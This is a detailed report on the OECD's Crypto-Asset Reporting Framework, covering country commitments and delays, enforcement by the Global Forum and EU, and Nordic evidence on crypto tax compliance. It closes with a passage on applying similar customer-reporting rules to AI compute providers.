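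| Taxable activity inside exchanges | Activity the framework covers | All activity | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $264 billion | $657 billion | 40% |
| $457 billion | $521 billion | $914 billion | 57% |
| $1,000 billion | $1,064 billion | $1,457 billion | 73% |

The true shares would all be lower, because some exchanges have no link to a participating country. But the calculation shows why it would be wrong to conclude that the framework misses 86% of taxable crypto activity.

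The estimate also depends on how countries apply the test of control, because it treats decentralised exchange trades as outside the framework. If countries required the companies behind the most popular websites to report, some of these trades would be covered. Neither The Block nor Crowdfund Insider explains how Chainalysis calculated the 14%, so it is hard to say how much this would change the estimate.

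Chainalysis also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells blockchain analysis and argues that tax authorities should combine such data with the framework's reports. That argument is sensible, and the commercial interest doesn't necessarily make the figure wrong. But a single company's estimate deserves caution, because such companies' figures differed widely when the FATF compared them in 2021.

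#### Entering and leaving through an exchange

Users of decentralised platforms often buy their first crypto-assets on an ordinary exchange and return to one when they want official currency. The academic paper *Decentralized Finance (DeFi) and Taxation* proposes regulating these entry and exit points. The framework already partly does this, even if nobody reports the trades on the platform itself, because reporting providers must report purchases, sales and transfers to private wallets.

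As with an offshore platform, a customer who withdraws a small amount from an exchange and later deposits much more gives the tax authority a reason to ask questions. The authority can learn more when the platform is decentralised, because the trades are usually on a public blockchain. Once it has the wallet addresses from the exchange, it can look up the trades and may be able to reconstruct most of the gain.

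The evidence may arrive late if the customer stays away from exchanges for several years, or be incomplete if the customer used a mixer. Someone who earns crypto-assets for work and spends them directly might never use a reporting provider.

The FATF warns that as payment systems develop, users may no longer need to convert crypto-assets into official currency through regulated businesses. If shops and landlords widely accept stablecoins, for example, someone could trade on a decentralised platform and live off the profits without going back to an exchange.

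Decentralised finance is still a small part of the market. The FATF puts it at around 4–6% of the total value of crypto-assets, with USD 86.6 billion deposited in May 2026. But deposits had grown by about 85% in three years. They also understate the importance of decentralised exchanges, which can handle a large volume of trades with relatively few assets.

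## How countries join and when exchanges begin

How much tax authorities learn will depend mainly on which countries require ordinary exchanges to report, and from when, whatever happens with decentralised platforms. News reports often say that a country has "joined" the framework, which can mean either that a minister has written a letter or that its tax authority is about to send data abroad. These steps can be several years apart.

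### Four stages of joining

A country normally goes through these stages:

1. The government makes a political commitment. It tells the Global Forum that it will adopt the framework in time to exchange data from a particular year.
2. The country writes the framework's rules into its own law.
3. It signs an exchange agreement, usually the CARF Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement. This sets out what tax authorities send one another and how.
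4. It activates a link with another country. Both sides have to do this before any data can move between them.

By February 2026, 76 countries and territories had committed to the framework, but only 56 had signed the exchange agreement by 3 March, according to CryptoSlate's *OECD Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* (2026). Signing does not by itself create an exchange link between two countries or territories. If the 47 that planned to start in 2027 all exchanged data with one another, they would need 47 × 46 ÷ 2 = 1,081 links. DAC8 provides the legal basis for links between EU members, while the others need the exchange agreement or a bilateral one.

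Countries don't always follow this order. Hungary must apply DAC8 because it belongs to the EU, but it isn't listed in the OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* (2025), the official register as of June 2025. By January 2026, Switzerland had enacted a law but decided not to apply it.

A country that commits to the framework must exchange data with every "interested appropriate" partner, according to *The Global Forum's CARF Commitment Process* (Manatta, 2024). A partner is interested if it wants to receive the data, and appropriate if it has adopted the framework and can keep the data confidential and secure. This stops a financial centre from committing and then sharing data only with countries whose residents rarely use its crypto exchanges.

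Countries that already exchange bank data have less to build and mainly lack the domestic law. They can adapt the website banks use to file their reports, and they can send crypto data over the same transmission system. The Global Forum has also checked how well these countries protect taxpayers' information under the CRS, and it can reuse the results if they handle crypto data in the same way.

### How the Global Forum decides whom to ask

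To identify the "relevant jurisdictions" the G20 meant, the Global Forum set up a working group, the CARF Group, and agreed on criteria for deciding whether a country has a significant crypto sector.

In August 2024, for example, the Global Forum's chair, Gaël Perraud, wrote to the Estonian finance minister that the CARF Group thought Estonia "very likely" to host such a sector. Officials on both sides were still discussing the analysis. If they confirmed it, the Global Forum would expect Estonia to commit by the Forum's annual meeting that November. Perraud asked for an answer by 31 October, and Manatta, who heads the secretariat, enclosed a draft reply for Estonian officials to use.

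Estonia committed to begin exchanges in 2027, or in 2028 if it faced "particular challenges". It had already announced with 58 others that it intended to start in 2027, so a short confirmation from an official was enough.

The criteria are based on where crypto businesses are rather than where their customers live. CoinGeek, a crypto news site, reports that India, the United States, Pakistan and Vietnam were the top four countries for crypto adoption in a 2025 ranking by Chainalysis. Pakistan was missing from the June 2025 register, which lists both the countries that had committed and the relevant ones that hadn't, probably because it has many users but few large providers. The system collects data from providers, so a country without any has no data to send.

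Such a country may still want to receive data, and any country can volunteer to join. Of the 76 countries that had committed, 20 were developing countries, according to *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025*, from the OECD.

The Global Forum continues to monitor the market for new countries to ask to join. According to *OECD CARF Statistics for 2026*, an article by Avinash D. (2026) for the crypto tax company KoinX, the Forum expects exchanges to begin within three years of identifying a country. Crypto businesses can move to a new country much faster than that.

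### The timetable and how far it has slipped

Providers in the first group of countries began collecting data on 1 January 2026, and tax authorities are due to exchange it in 2027. According to Jersey's States Assembly (2025), dozens of governments had agreed to work towards this common date. In the second group, collection starts in 2027 and exchanges start in 2028. The United States has a separate, later date.

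The first group has shrunk as the total has grown. The November 2025 figures below come from Avinash D.'s account of the Global Forum's monitoring update, and the February 2026 figures come from CryptoSlate's account of the latest register.

| Date of the list | First exchanges in 2027 | First exchanges later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 52 | 17 | 69 |
| November 2025 | 48 | 27 | 75 |
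| February 2026 | 47 | 29 | 76 |

In eight months, total commitments rose by seven, but the number planning to start in 2027 fell by five, so this first group's share dropped from 75% to 62%. Avinash D. gives 48 for the first group in February instead of 47, which makes little difference to the trend.

Switzerland, Canada and Mexico were in the first group in June 2025 but have since moved to the second, which already included Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. Several places where large exchanges do business will therefore send no information in 2027. The count of countries doesn't show this because San Marino and Japan each add one to the total.

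Some of the slippage came before June 2025. The 59 governments that had announced their intention by August 2024 were all aiming for 2027. A comparison of their names with the June 2025 register gives this result:

- 48 were still in the first group.
- Barbados, Singapore and the United States had moved to 2028.
- Argentina and Australia had not yet made a formal commitment, although the Global Forum considered them relevant.
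- Armenia, Belize, Chile, Hungary, Mauritius and Monaco were not on the register at all.

Israel, Kazakhstan, New Zealand and Uganda had since joined the first group, bringing it to 52. The original announcement left room for delay. In the version published by the US Treasury, governments said only that they would "work towards" the 2027 date, subject to their own legislative procedures.

#### Late laws in the EU

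The register records governments' commitments, so it may not show delays in their legislation. EU members had until 31 December 2025 to write DAC8 into national law. On 30 January 2026, the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 12 of the 27 for not reporting that they had done so, according to Avinash D. The 12 were Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain.

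All 12 had been in the first group in June 2025. A country that passes its law in the spring may still be able to exchange data for 2026 if the law covers the whole year. But its crypto exchanges will have opened accounts for months without a national law specifying what to ask customers, and will have to contact those customers again to get the required information.

### Switzerland's list of partners

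Switzerland finished its law but then stopped at choosing which countries to exchange data with. In June 2025 the government proposed exchanging crypto data from 2026 with 74 countries, including the UK, every EU member and most of the G20, but not the United States or Saudi Arabia (Swiss Federal Council, 2025).

On 3 November 2025 a committee of the National Council, the larger house of the Swiss parliament, suspended its work on the list of partner countries. Without partners, Swiss providers would have collected data that the tax authority couldn't send to anyone. On 26 November the government decided that the crypto rules would not apply in 2026, although they would become law that January. The Swiss Federal Department of Finance (2025) gave 2027 as the earliest starting date.

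On 28 September 2026, the Swiss parliament approved a procedure for checking partners, according to the Taiwanese news report *瑞士推加密資產申報框架 擬攜手57個地區啟動稅務資訊交換* (吳, 2026). The government will use it to assess whether each partner meets the OECD standard and can keep the data secure and confidential.

In November 2026 the Swiss government approved 57 partners for sharing data, 17 fewer than it had proposed the year before. They still include every EU member. Swiss crypto exchanges are due to start collecting data on 1 January 2027 at the earliest, and Switzerland would first share data with its partners in 2028.

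Even after approval, each of the 57 partners must want Swiss data and comply with the OECD standard before it receives any, according to Paperjam's *La Suisse met fin au secret fiscal sur les cryptos*. Switzerland could therefore activate at most 57 links under this decision, and it may have fewer in 2028.

### Australia's draft law

Australia was among the governments that aimed for 2027, but it hadn't formally committed by June 2025. In February 2026, it was no longer listed among the uncommitted countries.

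The Australian government published a draft law on 15 October 2026 and gave the public until 28 October to comment. According to the Treasury's *Crypto asset tax transparency* (2026), the draft brings the framework into Australian law, updates the CRS, and creates a separate domestic regime for transactions that involve Australian residents.

The domestic regime covers people the framework leaves out, such as a customer in Sydney who trades on an Australian exchange. The UK has also extended reporting to its own residents, and DAC8 does the same for the EU.

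Requiring exchanges to report on a country's own residents adds relatively little to their costs, since they have to ask every customer about tax residence anyway. It also removes an incentive for residents who want to avoid the yearly reports to choose a local exchange over one in a partner country.

To exchange data in 2028 with the rest of the second group, Australia needs its providers to collect it in 2027. That leaves little time, because the consultation closed about two months before the start of that year.

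### The United States

The United States has postponed its first exchanges twice. It initially joined the governments aiming for 2027, but the June 2025 register listed it under 2028, and by February 2026 its date had moved to 2029. US providers would begin collecting data in 2028, two years after providers in the first group.

In November 2025 the US Treasury sent a proposed rule to the White House for review. The Treasury normally still has to publish the proposal, consider comments and issue a final rule before any business has a new duty. The existing rules on crypto brokers are not a substitute, because they provide information to the US tax authority and not to the countries where foreign customers live.

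In December 2025, CoinGeek counted the United States among the "notable absentees", although the country had already committed to begin exchanges in 2029. The mistake is understandable, because tax authorities elsewhere would receive no US data under the framework in 2027 either way.

The US commitment still matters because the United States doesn't take part in the CRS. Foreign tax authorities can't get data about their residents' US bank accounts through the CRS, so the framework would give them more standardised information about crypto held in the United States than about money held there.

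### Relevant countries that have not committed

The Global Forum's list of relevant countries that have not committed is short and changes often. It had seven countries in May 2025, according to TAINA's *67 Jurisdictions Commit to Implement the Crypto Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)*. The Philippines committed soon afterwards, leaving six in June.

| Country | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
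| Argentina | Uncommitted | Uncommitted |
| Australia | Uncommitted | Off the list |
| El Salvador | Uncommitted | Uncommitted |
| Georgia | Not on the list | Uncommitted |
| India | Uncommitted, commitment in preparation | Uncommitted |
| Panama | Uncommitted, commitment in preparation | Off the list |
| Vietnam | Uncommitted | Uncommitted |

Panama was one of six countries that signed exchange agreements in New Delhi in December 2025, along with Montenegro, Oman, Peru, Rwanda and Uruguay, according to RegFollower. The signings covered the agreement for the framework and an addendum for the amended CRS.

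India is the most important country yet to commit, because it has so many crypto users. The OECD reported in June 2025 that India was preparing a commitment. India later hosted the Global Forum's annual meeting in New Delhi, but two months later it still had not committed.

India's 2026 reporting rules can give its tax authority data from crypto exchanges in India, but they can't make an exchange in London or Tokyo report its Indian customers to India. To get that data, India needs an information-exchange agreement and an active link with each country concerned. India already regulates foreign crypto providers under anti-money-laundering law and has had some of their websites taken down, so the missing commitment doesn't seem to come from indifference to offshore trading.

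Similarly, Argentina was among the governments that aimed to begin exchanges in 2027, and it requires many foreign providers to register, but it hadn't made a formal commitment by February 2026.

### What pressure the Global Forum can apply

The Global Forum presses countries to join by writing to ministers, publishing the names of countries that haven't committed, and reporting to the G20. It cannot fine a country or bar its crypto exchanges from foreign markets. Its methods have worked well for getting commitments, which require little of a government when it makes them. According to the Global Forum, the "vast majority" of jurisdictions with a relevant crypto sector had committed by late 2025.

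Getting a country to carry out its promise is harder, and the Global Forum's main tool for this is peer review, in which members assess one another's laws and practice. According to RegFollower, the Forum currently tracks whether each country reaches the main milestones on time. It can rate how well the framework works in practice only once there are exchanges to examine.

The CRS gives an idea of what those ratings might look like. The OECD (2025) reports that 97% of the 118 countries and territories it had assessed had laws that fully or largely met the standard. Results were much weaker when reviewers looked at how the rules worked in practice:

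| Rating for effectiveness | Number | Share of the 108 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 68 | 63% |
| Partially compliant | 19 | 18% |
| Non-compliant | 21 | 19% |

Eight years after the first CRS exchanges in 2017, more than a third of the countries reviewed still had serious weaknesses, although some of them had started later. A country would have a similar weakness under the framework if it passed the right law and sent files on time but never checked whether its crypto exchanges had reported the right customers.

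Follow-up has some effect. In 2025 the Global Forum began monitoring more closely 25 countries and territories with poor records on a related standard, which covers requests about particular taxpayers. Their governments had dealt with 29% of the recommendations, at least provisionally, and were working on another 54%. These figures cover only the first year and are based on the standards of a system much older than the framework.

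The EU has stronger means of enforcement against its own members than any that apply to Argentina or Vietnam. If a member state still doesn't pass its law after the Commission opens proceedings, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines.

The EU keeps a list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions outside its membership. Countries try to stay off it because being listed damages their reputation and allows member states to apply tax measures against them. The EU based its test for automatic exchange on the CRS, and it is unclear whether it has extended the test to the framework. If it has, a financial centre that ignored the Global Forum's letters would risk being listed and facing those measures. The threat would be weaker for India or the United States, which the EU would be reluctant to list.

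Some governments need help more than pressure, because writing the law takes specialists whom a small tax authority may not have. More than 50 countries and territories have asked the OECD for model legislation, according to Avinash D. In March and April 2026, the Global Forum held three regional workshops for over 295 participants from 59 jurisdictions (OECD, 2026). The officials practised applying the definitions and customer checks to realistic cases.

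The strongest incentive to join may be the data. A country that stays out receives no reports from participating countries, even when its residents use exchanges there. This matters a lot to a large country that taxes gains on crypto-assets, but hardly at all to a small territory with no income tax, which may also have the most crypto business to lose by joining.

### What a late joiner gains and what others lose

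While a country is outside the framework, its crypto exchanges can let foreign customers trade without being reported each year to their home tax authority. The exchanges also avoid the cost of collecting self-certifications. Some customers and businesses may move there as a result, although nobody has yet measured how many.

This disadvantages the countries where the customers live. The table shows when a tax authority in the first group would receive data on a resident's trades, if the schedule doesn't change and the authority has an active exchange relationship with the provider's country.

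| Year of the trade | UK provider | Swiss provider | US provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2027 | Never | Never |
| 2027 | 2028 | 2028 | Never |
| 2028 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |

Suppose a man in Portugal bought bitcoin on a Swiss exchange for €50,000 in 2024 and sells it there for €120,000. If he sells in February 2027, the Portuguese tax authority should learn about the sale in 2028, but no automatic report will cover it if he sells in October 2026. Because the starting date is public, he can choose to sell before reporting begins.

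Later reports don't make up for the missed year, because they contain transactions, not balances. A bank that begins reporting under the CRS a year late still reports the customer's account balance, but a crypto exchange that begins a year late reports nothing about a customer who sold everything the year before. Portugal could still ask Switzerland about the man, but it would first need a reason to suspect him. It might get one if he leaves the €120,000 in a Swiss bank account, because the CRS covers such accounts.

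The nexus rules require some companies to report even if their home country has not yet joined. For example, a Swiss company with an office in France, or with authorisation to operate in the EU, has to report there even before Switzerland takes part.

A country that joins late also has to wait longer for data on its own residents. Switzerland won't get a report on a Swiss resident who trades in London in 2026, because it isn't yet taking part in the exchanges. If the United States starts in 2029, its tax authority will begin receiving such data from the UK two years after Portugal's.

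A government whose crypto exchanges compete with those in Singapore and Dubai has little reason to impose the rules a year before they do, and each country that moves to the second group makes it easier for the next to ask for more time. The Global Forum therefore insists on a "level playing field" and tries to hold countries to common dates. Because the second group is now larger, a further postponement by any one member would be more noticeable, but more of the system also depends on laws that countries such as Australia had not yet finished in late 2026.

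## What is known about the likely effect on tax compliance

No tax authority had received data under the framework by December 2026, so the evidence on whether it will lead people to pay more tax is indirect. The best evidence comes from Norway and Denmark, where tax authorities obtained customer records from domestic exchanges years earlier and researchers compared those records with tax returns.

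The case for expecting an effect depends on four claims:

1. Many people don't declare their crypto-assets.
2. People declare more when somebody else reports on them.
3. Tax authorities can match the reports to taxpayers.
4. Most users won't move to places where nobody reports.

### How many people declare

Meling, Mogstad and Vestre (2024), in *Crypto Tax Evasion*, combined Norwegian tax returns for 2021 with a national survey of crypto-asset ownership and with trading records that the tax authority had subpoenaed from domestic exchanges. Norway taxes wealth as well as gains, so people must declare their holdings even if they have sold nothing.

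| Norwegian holders in 2021 | Number | Declared | Share not declaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 308,287 | 36,549 | 88% |
| People with crypto-assets from domestic exchanges | 80,888 | 16,507 | 80% |
| People with crypto-assets only from elsewhere | 227,399 | 20,042 | 91% |

The first and last rows depend on the survey, which only a quarter of those invited answered. If crypto owners were more willing than others to respond, the survey overstates the number of holders and the share not declaring. If some owners hid their holdings from the survey, the true share not declaring is higher than the survey estimate. The 80% figure doesn't have these problems, because the researchers linked each customer's exchange records to the same person's tax return.

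These rates are high even for income and assets that no third party reports. Meling and colleagues compare them with earlier estimates of 45% for self-employment income and 71% for real estate abroad.

The number of Norwegians declaring crypto rose from 6,470 in 2019 to over 73,000 for 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Norway sees surge in cryptocurrency tax declarations*. This was before Norwegian exchanges began yearly reporting in January 2026. But ownership has grown too. The survey put it at 9.8% of the population in 2022, or roughly 440,000 people. If that number was still right in 2024, about 83% of holders were not declaring.

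Results from Denmark are similar. Boas and Barake (2024) studied the customers of all three Danish exchanges in *Enforcing Taxes on Cryptocurrencies*, a working paper updated in August 2026. In every year from 2017 to 2021, more than 90% of those who sold crypto-assets declared neither a gain nor a loss. This probably understates non-compliance, because the method treats anyone who declared any amount as compliant. Large sellers were more compliant. By 2021, people who declared nothing made 55% of the sales by the top tenth of sellers, compared with around 90% of the sales by everyone else.

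The American figures are harder to interpret. *Who reports cryptocurrency to the IRS?* (Hoopes, Menzer and Wilde, 2025) found tax records of crypto activity for 17.4 million people between 2013 and 2021, or 6.5% of adults. Surveys suggest that 12–21% of adults had owned crypto-assets by then. *Unpacking Crypto Tax Compliance* (TCU Neeley School of Business, 2026) concludes from this comparison that only 32–56% of owners may be reporting. However, an American who buys bitcoin and keeps it has no sale to report, so some of this non-reporting is legal.

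### What people do when exchanges report

The claim that reporting improves compliance comes largely from research on ordinary income. Kleven and colleagues (2011) used random audits in Denmark and found that people rarely hid income that an employer or bank had already reported, but hid much more of the income that no one else reported.

The Norwegian result shows why crypto-assets may be different. The domestic exchanges had been handing over identifiable records since 2019, and the tax authority publicised this every year, yet 80% of their customers still declared nothing. One likely reason is that Norwegians receive a tax return with their wages and bank balances already filled in and would have to change a figure to hide them, whereas they could hide crypto-assets by leaving a box empty because the authority didn't fill those in.

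The framework doesn't require countries to prefill this box on the tax return. Foreign data may also arrive too late to be included, since Norwegians receive their returns in April and reports from other countries may come months later.

#### The Danish subpoenas

The best causal evidence comes from Denmark, where the tax authority unexpectedly subpoenaed the domestic exchanges in January 2019. Boas and Barake compared 9,903 people who had used these exchanges with 8,088 who had used only foreign ones. The two groups' declared gains had moved together before the subpoenas. By 2020, the gap between them had widened by an amount equal to 104% of what the Danish-exchange users declared in 2017.

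That percentage sounds enormous because people had declared so little to begin with. The researchers therefore also estimated the increase as a share of actual gains:

- Users of Danish exchanges declared gains of DKK 10.2 million in 2017, so the increase was 1.04 × 10.2 = DKK 10.6 million.
- Foreign-exchange users' declared gains fell by 56.1% from 2017 to 2020. With the same fall, the Danish-exchange users would have declared 10.2 × 0.439 = DKK 4.48 million.
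- In 2017 people had declared only 11.2% of their gains. At that rate, DKK 4.48 million in declared gains implies actual gains of 4.48 ÷ 0.112 = DKK 40 million.
- The increase was therefore 10.6 ÷ 40 = 26.5% of actual gains.

On these figures, the declared share rose from about 11% to 38%, so most gains still went undeclared. The estimate's margin of error alone allows an effect of between about 10% and 43% of gains. The estimate also assumes that the 2017 rate would have stayed the same without the subpoenas.

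The framework could have a larger effect than the Danish authority's two requests for past trades, which gave customers no reason to expect yearly reports. Under the framework, the exchange asks customers for a self-certification, which is itself a fairly clear warning.

#### Letters and questions

In November 2020, the Norwegian tax authority sent reminder letters to 1,401 people who had declared crypto-assets for 2018 but not for 2019. In the letters, the authority mentioned that it had access to crypto transaction data. Meling and colleagues found that 44.9% of the recipients declared crypto-assets in their next return, compared with 19.5% of a group that received no letter. After adjusting for factors such as age and income, they estimated that each letter brought in USD 122 in tax and cost USD 30.

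This probably overstates the effect letters would have on other people. The recipients had declared before, so they knew how and had once been willing to. The comparison group was domestic-exchange customers who hadn't declared for 2019, many of whom may never have declared.

In the United States, the IRS added a question about virtual currency to the tax return in 2019. Hoopes and colleagues found that reporting then increased among people who prepared their own returns and whose sales no third party reported. Some may not have known that they owed tax, while others may have thought the IRS was more likely to catch them. If not knowing is a large part of the problem, a well-timed reminder could achieve much of the framework's aim, though the tax authority would still need the data to know whom to remind.

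#### Prices

Cong, Tang and Zhang looked for the effect of reporting in crypto prices, because a tax that traders expect to pay should influence what they will pay for an asset. According to Moone (2025), in *How tax regulation, transparency are reshaping cryptocurrency*, the researchers found that prices on exchanges that check customers' identities responded more strongly to local taxes. This suggests that traders on these exchanges expect to pay more of the tax they owe.

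This evidence is weaker than the Nordic tax records because the researchers didn't observe anyone's tax return. According to Georgetown McDonough School of Business' *Clear Chains, Fair Gains*, they also had to estimate where an exchange's customers lived from the location of its web traffic. A trader who uses a VPN would appear in the wrong country.

### Matching reports to taxpayers

The Danish tax authority couldn't match about half of the customers in its exchange data (14,104 of 28,334) to an individual taxpayer. Only 86 of these were identifiable as firms.

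Poor customer records were the main reason some individuals couldn't be matched. For 2016–2018, the exchanges didn't systematically collect taxpayer numbers, so the authority had to compare names, addresses and dates of birth with the population register. Almost 98% of the unmatched individuals' transactions had no date of birth. Boas and Barake note that these customers traded less often than the others. Together, though, they made 36% of all purchases by value.

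From 2019, Danish exchanges had to check identities and record taxpayer numbers, which the authority could use directly. The framework requires the same kind of information, so matching is unlikely to fail for 50% of customers who have given valid self-certifications. Matching will be harder where a country doesn't issue taxpayer numbers or where a customer has given a false country of residence.

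A successful match doesn't establish how much tax someone owes, because the reports often lack the original purchase price. In the Danish data, 8.7% of investors had sold more crypto-assets than the records showed them buying. They may have bought the rest before 2016 or transferred it from elsewhere. The share of investors with incomplete records must be higher, because someone can have unrecorded purchases without selling more than the recorded ones.

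TCU Neeley School of Business reports that crypto tax services can calculate very different taxable incomes from the same transaction history. A taxpayer and a tax authority could therefore disagree about a gain even if both are honest and have complete records.

The tax return can be an obstacle too. Danes declare crypto gains in a field for "other personal income", along with certain scholarships and employee benefits. If someone enters DKK 20,000 there, the tax authority can't tell from the return whether any of it came from bitcoin. A separate field for crypto-assets would make the framework's reports easier to use, and a country can add one on its own.

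### Whether users move out of reach

Boas and Barake also tested whether the Danish subpoenas pushed people towards foreign exchanges. They couldn't see trades abroad, so they used bank transfers to and from accounts linked to foreign crypto exchanges. They compared 835 people who had used both Danish and foreign exchanges before 2019 with 8,733 who had used only foreign ones.

After the subpoenas, people in the first group were 5 percentage points more likely to make such a transfer in a given quarter than expected from the comparison group's behaviour. In an average quarter before 2019, 15.3% of them had been active on Danish exchanges, so the increase was about a third of that share.

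The 32.7% figure is probably an upper limit for Danish users as a whole, because the people it covers already had foreign accounts and could move easily. They accounted for 11.3% of trading on the Danish exchanges, so if nobody else moved, the shift was 3.7% of domestic activity (0.113 × 32.7%). The range from 3.7% to 32.7% is wide, and it measures how many people were active abroad, not how much they traded there.

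The shift also looks less dramatic in the raw numbers. In the last quarter of 2018, 63 of the 835 Danish-exchange users made a transfer involving a foreign exchange, and four years later 37 did. Over the same period, the comparison group's number fell from 907 to 173. The Danish-exchange users gave up foreign exchanges more slowly than the comparison group, rather than rushing to them. They may have been more committed traders, but the two groups had moved in parallel through the boom and crash before 2019 and separated soon after the subpoenas, which supports the researchers' explanation.

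India is sometimes cited as a case of much larger migration. *Taxes And Takedowns*, a report by the Indian think tank Esya Centre, says trading on the country's domestic exchanges has fallen by almost two-thirds since April 2022. It says the decline accelerated after India required a tax deduction on each trade, and that investors avoided the deduction by using VPNs and trading directly with one another. Unlike reporting, the deduction takes money from honest traders on every trade. A worldwide crash in crypto prices in 2022 may also have contributed to the decline. The Indian figures show how easily users can change exchanges, but they are weak evidence of how many would do so because of reporting alone.

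The framework should reduce the kind of movement to foreign exchanges seen in Denmark. In 2019, a Dane could avoid the subpoenas by opening an account at almost any foreign exchange. Many of those exchanges now have to report too. Boas and Barake regard their results as support for international reporting. People can still move to an exchange in a country that starts later or hasn't joined, or to a decentralised platform. Boas and Barake cite an estimate that 14% of crypto trading took place through decentralised channels in 2025.

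Moving abroad may not hide all crypto trading, because the Danish tax authority has searched international bank transfers for signs of it since November 2020 and uses the results to choose whom to audit. In an article summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Not “Super Tax Havens” After All* (2026), the tax scholar Omri Marian argues that crypto-assets are no better for evading tax than cash or secrecy jurisdictions, and may be worse. If so, closing off crypto-assets might send some determined evaders back to older methods.

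### How much tax is at stake

Most people who fail to declare their crypto seem to owe little tax. Meling and colleagues estimated that the average Norwegian non-declarer owed between USD 200 and USD 1,087 for 2021. The lower figure is what non-declaring customers of domestic exchanges owed on their trades there. The upper figure is the average of USD 1,035 owed by people who did declare, plus 5% for under-reporting.

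Multiplying the average by the roughly 272,000 people who didn't declare gives a total of USD 54 million to USD 295 million. The amounts depend heavily on the market. The average was between USD 74 and USD 543 for 2020, and no more than USD 48 for 2019.

Boas and Barake estimate that unpaid tax on crypto in Denmark came to DKK 419 million in 2021, or 1.4% of the country's tax revenue from financial assets. That is about DKK 1,070 (somewhat less than USD 200) for each active investor. They extrapolated from 2,401 people on Danish exchanges to an estimated 390,181 investors, so the figure could be badly wrong if users of foreign exchanges behave differently. If the framework recovered a quarter of this sum, Denmark would gain roughly DKK 105 million a year.

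Worldwide estimates are even rougher. Baer, De Mooij and colleagues (2023), in *Taxing Cryptocurrencies*, suggest that the capital gains tax at stake may be in the tens of billions of dollars. Georgetown McDonough School of Business quotes USD 10 billion for income tax and USD 118.5 billion for value added tax. These are estimates of how much tax crypto-assets could generate, not how much reporting would recover. The framework would do little about value added tax because it was designed to report customers' trades rather than shops' sales.

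#### What it costs to collect

The small sums matter because enforcement costs money. The Norwegian authority estimates that an audit by letter, in which the taxpayer has to send in documents, costs it USD 180. Meling and colleagues compared this with the tax that such an audit might recover:

| Whom the authority audits | Expected tax recovered, 2021 | Worth the USD 180 cost? |
|---|---|---|
| A random Norwegian | At most USD 65 | No |
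| A random person with undeclared crypto-assets | USD 200 to USD 1,087 | Yes, though perhaps only just |

The framework may benefit a tax authority financially mainly by helping it find the people in the second row. But in a year like 2020, auditing all of them might cost more than it raised. The authority would do better to send cheap letters to most of them and audit those with the largest sales. In Denmark, the top tenth of investors by sales accounted for 55% of the unpaid tax.

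These calculations count only the authority's costs, not the time and legal fees of the people it audits or what exchanges spend on customer checks and reporting systems. They also leave out the tax that others may pay because they fear an audit.

More honest declarations don't always raise more revenue. Cong, Landsman and colleagues (2023), in *Tax-Loss Harvesting with Cryptocurrencies*, found that closer scrutiny by the US authorities led American traders to sell more assets at a loss and that they could legally set those losses against their gains. In Denmark, however, users of the domestic exchanges declared fewer losses after the subpoenas than the comparison group, perhaps because they were less willing to claim false ones.

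### What the 2027 data could show

Once the first files arrive, a tax authority can count how many reported users it matches to a taxpayer, and how many of those people declared crypto-assets for 2026. For many countries, this would be the first direct evidence about residents who use foreign exchanges. The Nordic researchers could study such people only through surveys, tax returns and bank transfers.

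These counts alone won't show the framework's effect. Some people will have declared their 2026 gains because they expected a report, and the counts won't distinguish them from people who have always declared honestly. Changes in crypto prices will also affect the totals. In Denmark, the gains declared by users of domestic exchanges were only about 48% higher in 2020 than in 2017, but the effect of reporting appeared much larger once the researchers accounted for the fall in gains declared by the comparison group.

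UK exchanges began collecting data a year before Swiss ones are due to, which could help measure the effect of reporting. Portugal could compare the 2026 tax returns of residents who used UK exchanges in 2025 with those of residents who used Swiss ones. It would need another source, such as bank transfers, to identify the two groups. A small difference in the first year wouldn't prove that reporting had failed, since the Danish effect on declared gains wasn't statistically clear until the 2020 tax year.

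Movement out of the reporting system will take longer to measure. A sudden increase in reported withdrawals to private wallets could be a sign that people are leaving, but no comparable reports exist for 2025, and people who left before 2026 won't appear in the data.

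## Applying the model to providers of AI computing power

Companies that rent out computing power for AI could be the next businesses, after banks and crypto exchanges, to report on their customers. Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips called accelerators, often thousands at once. Because a data centre of that size is expensive to build, many developers rent time in one from a compute provider.

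A reporting system for these companies might have four steps:

1. A compute provider finds out who its large customers are and who owns them.
2. It adds up how much computing power each of them uses.
3. It reports the totals to a national authority.
4. The authority shares the reports with the other parties to an international agreement on AI.

Researchers have proposed versions of the early steps since 2023, but they based them on banks' anti-money-laundering checks. Nobody appears to have compared the idea with CARF in print, so the definition and comparison below are new. No regulator or company has tried them out.

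### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make compute providers identify their largest customers. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to check who was renting their AI chips. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that US export controls barred it from buying.

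The scheme would apply to customers whose use of computing power exceeded a threshold. Egan and Heim wanted to set the threshold in total operations, the number of calculations that the rented chips perform, and suggested starting at roughly the amount that developers had used to train the leading models of 2023. A provider would collect the names of the customer's directors and owners and ask what the computing power was for. It would also set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that it could finish its checks before the customer reached it.

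Under this scheme, the provider would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, so an ordinary developer could cross the threshold without the government hearing about it. Possible signs of high risk included links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models needed. Such a report resembles a bank's report of a suspicious transaction more than a CARF report.

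Egan and Heim also drew two warnings from the history of banking. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when a $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Once banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting large transactions into smaller ones.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for compute providers. Besides keeping records, providers would protect AI models from theft, verify what customers told regulators, and in some cases cut off customers who broke the rules. The paper argued that providers could do much of this with information they already had for billing, without looking at a customer's code or data. It also argued that many countries would need to adopt the scheme, because developers could otherwise move to places with less oversight.

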